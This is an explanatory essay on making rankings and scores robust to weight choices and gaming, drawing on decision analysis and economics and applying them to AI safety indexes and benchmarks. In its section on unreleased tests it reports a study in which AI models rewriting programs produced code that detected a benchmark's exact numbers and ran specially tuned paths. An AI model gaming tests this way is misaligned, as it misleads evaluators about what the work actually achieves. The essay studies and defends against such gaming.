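*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) proposed a systematic way to compare alternatives for groups whose members don't want to state their weights. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a computer draws many sets of weights at random, ranks the alternatives under each set, and counts how often each alternative comes first. An alternative's acceptability index is the share of draws in which it comes first. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the count to every rank.

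The letting agent's three flats have only two criteria, so we need to draw only the weight on space. If every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the results are:

| Flat | First | Second | Third | Average weight on space when it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.6% | 6.9% | 37.5% | 72% |
| B | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0% | 37% |
| C | 28.6% | 8.9% | 62.5% | 14% |

A and C can each rank anywhere from first to third, but A wins about twice as often. B seldom wins and never comes last. The final column gives each flat's "central weights", which describe a typical person who would choose it. The method also allows for uncertain measurements. If B's mark for location could be anything from 30 to 50 instead of exactly 40, B would win under its central weights about 72 per cent of the time.

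The analyst still has to decide which weights to draw from. A wins 78 per cent of the draws if the weight on space can vary from 40 to 60 per cent, but B wins 72 per cent if it can vary from 30 to 50 per cent. Both ranges include equal weights, so a dishonest analyst could pick whichever one makes their preferred option win more often.

Some AI evaluations now include tests of this kind. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) scores four AI models that judge whether other models' answers are safe, and recalculates their ranking under 2,000 random sets of weights. But random weights can miss the effect of other scoring choices. Whether DeepSeek or Gemini-Flash comes last depends largely on how the researchers count Gemini's unreadable answers.

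*SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, tests how sensitive its ranking is to the weights by drawing 500 sets of them. The test combines the scores slightly differently from the published ranking, so four models rank differently in the two even when the weights are the same. A publisher should therefore run the test on the exact formula it publishes. *SlopBench* also resamples its writing tasks 500 times in a separate test, in which only Mistral Large has a single plausible rank.

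The most useful report may be a plain sentence saying which parts of a ranking depend on the scoring rule. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models change their tone on request, states that the same four models rank highest and the same two lowest under every scoring rule tried. It adds that the order within the top three is an artefact of the weights.

IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, which describes trials of the method on the benefits and risks of medicines, reports that the results are simple to interpret but the calculations are demanding. A publisher may mind losing a clear winner more than doing the calculations. It can still name a winner alongside the percentages, but then most readers will probably remember only the winner.

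### Stopping strengths from making up for weaknesses

Even with random weights, a weighted sum lets a strength on one criterion offset a weakness on another. A publisher can limit this with a floor, the minimum result an alternative must reach on a criterion, or a veto, which prevents a good overall grade if one result is very bad. The minimum rule is the strictest limit because it scores an alternative only by its worst result.

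Here is what two such rules do to the Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies from July 2026. The last column applies a made-up cap, under which no company can score more than one full grade above its worst domain:

| Company | Published average | Domains with an F | Minimum | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0 | D+ | 2.30 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0 | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0 | D | 2.00 |
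| Meta | 1.32 | 1 | F | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 3 | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 2 | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 3 | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 4 | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 5 | F | 0.33 |

Under the minimum rule, which grades each company by its lowest score, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information no longer makes up for its D+ on existential safety. Nobody can call the best company's result a C+, and changing the weights has no effect. But the rule also reduces nine different scores to three grades, so Meta, with one F, gets the same result as Mistral, with five.

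Every company's lowest grade equals its grade for existential safety, so in this table the minimum rule has the same effect as giving that domain all the weight. As long as Meta kept its F in existential safety, neither improving nor neglecting the other five domains would change its overall score.

The minimum rule removes the weights, but the publisher still decides how to group the criteria. If the institute merged existential safety with safety frameworks and averaged the two, Meta's lowest grade would rise from F to D−.

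Ties are easier to fix. We can compare companies on their worst grade, then on their second worst if those are equal, and so on. This ranks all nine without ties, and the order matches the published one except that Alibaba is above Z.ai. This rule is an extreme form of ordered weighted averaging, so it also cannot make one domain matter more than another.

The cap is gentler because it keeps the published order of all nine companies, though it cuts Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 0.38 to 0.02, since both have the same worst grade. But someone has to choose the size of the cap, and a company just below it has a strong reason to dispute its grade in one domain.

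### Deciding before the data arrive

A publisher can try out different floors as easily as different weights, then publish the formula it likes best. It can rule this out by announcing the criteria, weights, end points, treatment of missing results and rules of entry before it collects any data.

Developers should also have to commit themselves. The disputed study of Chatbot Arena by Singh and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 there before launch and published only the best. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resamples 4,676 of the site's match-ups, with a median of 163 per model, and estimates that picking the best of 27 equally good versions adds about 45 rating points by luck alone.

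With 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch, the projected gain falls to 10 points. If a single AI judge with a single prompt replaces the human voters, the gain is still 41 points, because more comparisons don't remove the judge's quirks. The remedy is to name the entry in advance or to rate the chosen version on fresh votes.

The rules for choosing which alternatives to score matter less when each score is independent of the others. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its July index based on a leaderboard from 11 April 2026, their continued investment and a wish to cover three continents. It then used its discretion to keep DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten. Because the reviewers grade against absolute standards, including DeepSeek could not change the order of the other companies.

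Fixed rules also go out of date as models master the tests. A publisher can set in advance the conditions for replacing a test, such as five models scoring above 95 per cent. It might still see who will gain from the new test, but it won't have chosen when to make the change.

When the method does change, readers need to see the same data scored under both versions. Suppose a company scored 60 last year and 58 this year, and the new method would have given it 55 last year. Its practices have improved by three points on the new scale, even though its published score has fallen by two. Chile's case shows why publishers should recalculate ranks as well as scores.

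Recalculating a score requires explicit weights. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both under current harms. Its reviewers weight indicators by judgement, so nobody can work out what their July grades would have been without the two new ones. The institute could ask reviewers for a second grade based on the old list, though this would take more of their time.

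### When the score changes behaviour

So far the results have stayed the same while the publisher changed the rules. But companies work towards whatever a score rewards. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this for an employee with several tasks. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) explains that a stronger reward for one task typically draws effort away from the others. If an important task is hard to measure, it may therefore be better to reward every task weakly, including those that are easy to measure.

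Suppose a developer has ten engineers to divide between preventing biological misuse and preventing cyberattacks. Each engineer adds 1 point to the biology score or 0.8 points to the cyber score, and the two scores count equally. To get the highest overall score, the developer will assign all ten to biology. If the publisher raises the weight on cyber to more than 1.25 times the weight on biology, the developer will move all ten to cyber. The developer is willing to work on both only if the ratio is exactly 1.25, because every split then gives the same overall score.

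A second developer might find cyber easier, and the publisher may not know which developer is which. Ederer and colleagues prove that, in that case, no published set of linear rewards can get both developers to work on both tasks, even if each can choose its own weights from a menu.

**Random weights.** Suppose the publisher announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done and count only one of the two scores. A developer that cares only about its average score will still put all its engineers on biology. A cautious developer will split them to avoid the risk of a zero. If it values a score by its square root, it will put 5.6 engineers on biology and 4.4 on cyber. Its average score falls from 5 to 4.6, but it now does substantial work on both dangers.

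The lottery has to be harsh enough to change how the developer assigns its engineers. A draw between weights of 70/30 and 30/70 would leave all ten on biology. A harsher lottery exposes the developer to more risk. An employer would have to pay an employee to accept that risk, and a company might avoid it by refusing to take part.

Ederer and colleagues show that published weights do better when the publisher knows which task each agent finds easier, when agents aren't cautious enough to work on both, or when balance between the tasks matters little. Random weights do better when, for example, agents find one task only slightly easier than the other, or when they are very cautious and the measurements are precise.

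These results cover only linear rewards, and the paper acknowledges that a more complicated published formula could do better. In the example, the minimum rule would also produce balance, without a lottery. The developer would put 4.4 engineers on biology and 5.6 on cyber, and score 4.4 on both. Random weights may work poorly for leaderboards, because a company that cares mainly about coming first may welcome a gamble.

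**Less weight on what people can game.** The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why a publisher should underuse a result that people can manipulate. In a simple version of their model, a developer has true quality $q$ and gaming ability $g$. The more weight $b$ the publisher puts on the reported result $x$, the more the developer inflates it:

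$$x=q+b\,g \qquad \text{score}=b\,x+\text{constant}$$

The constant corrects for the average amount of gaming. If everybody gamed equally, it would remove the problem entirely. But some developers are better at gaming than others, and a reader can't tell whether a high result reflects quality or gaming. If $q$ and $g$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error of the score is

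$$(1-b)^2+b^4$$

The first term is what the publisher loses by ignoring part of the result, and the second is the noise from gaming.

| Weight on the reported result | How the publisher arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the result | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data | 0.32 |
| 1 | Assumes that nobody will game it | 1.00 |

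Trusting the result completely is as bad as ignoring it. The best weight is hard to keep because it is lower than the one the publisher would reach by repeatedly re-estimating the formula. Once developers have responded to a weight of 0.59, a new estimate will give 0.74, and a publisher that adopts it will bring the gaming back.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the idea to scores with several measures. In one example, two measures are equally informative before anyone games them, but the standard deviation of gaming ability is twice as large on the second. The best combined score gives the first measure about 56 per cent of the total weight and the second about 44. Ball also finds that if the people being scored are indifferent to risk, randomising the weights adds error without reducing gaming, because they respond to the average weight.

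Designing scores this way has some practical support, since Ball describes a field experiment in which a rule that anticipated manipulation outperformed one that did not. But both models treat every response to the score as gaming. If a developer can also raise its result by making its AI model safer, a lower weight reduces the reward for doing so. The publisher also needs to know which measures are easy to game and how much developers differ, and developers have no reason to help it find out.

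### Secret weights and public checks

The case for keeping a scoring method secret is like the case for unseen exam questions. Students who don't know what will come up have to study the whole syllabus. According to Ederer and colleagues, law schools raised their *U.S. News* rankings by cutting full-time places and creating jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

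Secrecy could also make a score less accurate. Ball points out that if developers form different beliefs about the hidden formula, they will game it to different degrees, and those differences make results hard to interpret. If the publisher uses the same secret weights every year, developers may also infer them from past scores.

Secrecy also does not correct badly chosen weights. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which no developer can see the weights that 13 benchmarks give to different abilities. On average, the benchmarks overweight reasoning and coding compared with what users need, so developers that follow the scores invest in the wrong mix of abilities.

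The main objection to keeping the weights secret is that outsiders can't tell whether the publisher changed them to favour somebody. A company with a bad score also can't check the arithmetic or argue that a weight is unreasonable. For a score that affects contracts or legal duties, these drawbacks seem to outweigh a reduction in gaming that depends on how companies respond to risk.

Keeping the weights secret temporarily avoids much of the problem. A publisher can announce several possible sets of weights and choose one by public lottery after the assessment. Alternatively, it can fix a secret set beforehand and post a digital fingerprint calculated from the weights and a long random number. Once it releases the weights and the number, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the weights haven't changed. This check doesn't show that the weights were reasonable, or that nobody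 leaked them.

### Checking the inputs

Audits can find false data, which formulas can only discount. Suppose a false figure adds three points to a company's score and the publisher checks one company in ten. For cheating not to pay off on average, a company that gets caught must lose more than 27 points in addition to the three it gained. If the publisher checks half of the companies, a penalty of just over three points is enough. Rare audits are cheaper, but they need penalties that would be very harsh for a company that made an honest mistake.

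The Future of Life Institute accepts companies' reports without verifying them, but its 2026 survey asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. The answers help reviewers decide how far to trust an evaluation, although they are also self-reported.

**Unreleased tests.** Developers can't train on the questions in a test they can't see. Unreleased tests can also reveal gaming that nobody intended. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrite programs, keeping a new version whenever it scored better. They never asked the models to game the test, but 30 per cent of the improvements failed to carry over to settings the researchers had held back. Some programs checked for the exact numbers used in the benchmark and ran specially tuned code when they found them.

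Repeated use weakens a hidden test too, because each score gives the developer a little information about it. In the paper's mathematical model, the possible score inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of rounds to test size. A test that developers can try four times as many times therefore has to be four times as large to give the same protection.

A hidden test also requires trust in the people who hold it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) criticises the arrangements for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, and the two organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI may have kept its promise not to train on the problems, but the promise was only verbal, so outsiders have little to hold it to. A written contract and immediate disclosure of the funding would have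 cost almost nothing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report results selectively. It compared models' estimated ability on the benchmarks developers seemed most likely to target with their estimated ability on the rest. The difference was 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress at the study's estimated rate, and was not statistically significant. This makes large, widespread distortion of one group of benchmarks less likely, but an average could hide a few serious cases, and the comparison would miss gaming that affected both groups equally.

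**Independent access.** An evaluator that runs the test itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's figures. It still needs to confirm that it is testing the same model customers will use. It may also depend on the developer for access next time, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A law or contract that guarantees access would reduce this pressure, though the developer would have to share a valuable model more widely.

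**Separating raters from advisers.** An organisation that advises the companies it rates has a stake in their results, as the World Bank and SaferAI did. Banning such work would remove the conflict, but companies might lose useful advice, since people who can rate a safety framework can often write one. A less restrictive rule is for someone else to score the organisation's clients, much as a colleague reviewed Klyman's work at Stanford.

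### Which defences conflict

Each of the four ways of gaming a score has its own defences, but some of these make another kind of gaming easier:

| What someone manipulates | Defences against it | Defences elsewhere that make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Advance commitment, acceptability analysis, the minimum rule | Secret weights |
| The list of alternatives | Fixed reference scales, entry rules set in advance, pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
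| A judge's grades | Median grading, publication of each judge's grades | The minimum rule |
| The measured inputs | Audits, unreleased tests, random weights, less weight on gameable measures, mean win rate | Weights announced in advance |

The minimum rule gives one hostile judge much more power than averaging does. If one of four reviewers marked OpenAI down by two full grades on existential safety, its average over six domains would fall by only 0.08. But its minimum would fall by 0.5, from 1.3 to 0.8, dropping it from joint first to third, behind Google DeepMind. Taking the median of the reviewers' grades within each domain before taking the minimum would give much better protection.

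Mean win rate is hard to inflate by training on the test, but adding weak models can change the ranking. Pairwise majority resists strong challengers about as well and sometimes avoids this trade-off. Gordienko and colleagues found that on both leaderboards they studied, one model beat every other on a majority of tasks. The publishers could therefore have named a winner that adding weaker models would not displace. Models below first place can still form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

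Reducing the weight of gameable measures conflicts with publishing separate indicators. Ball's score works because its users see only the total. If they could also see the components, they would weight the underweighted measure as heavily as the latest data seem to justify, and the people being scored would go back to gaming it. A publisher that follows Ball's advice must therefore withhold data that readers could use to check the score. It could give the components to an auditor instead, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

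Keeping test questions unreleased makes it harder to compare results over time. The publisher has to replace questions as they leak, and a model's score may then change because the new questions are harder. To measure how much of the change comes from the test, the publisher can keep some of the old questions for a year and run both sets on the same models. However, developers have had the most time to learn the questions it keeps.
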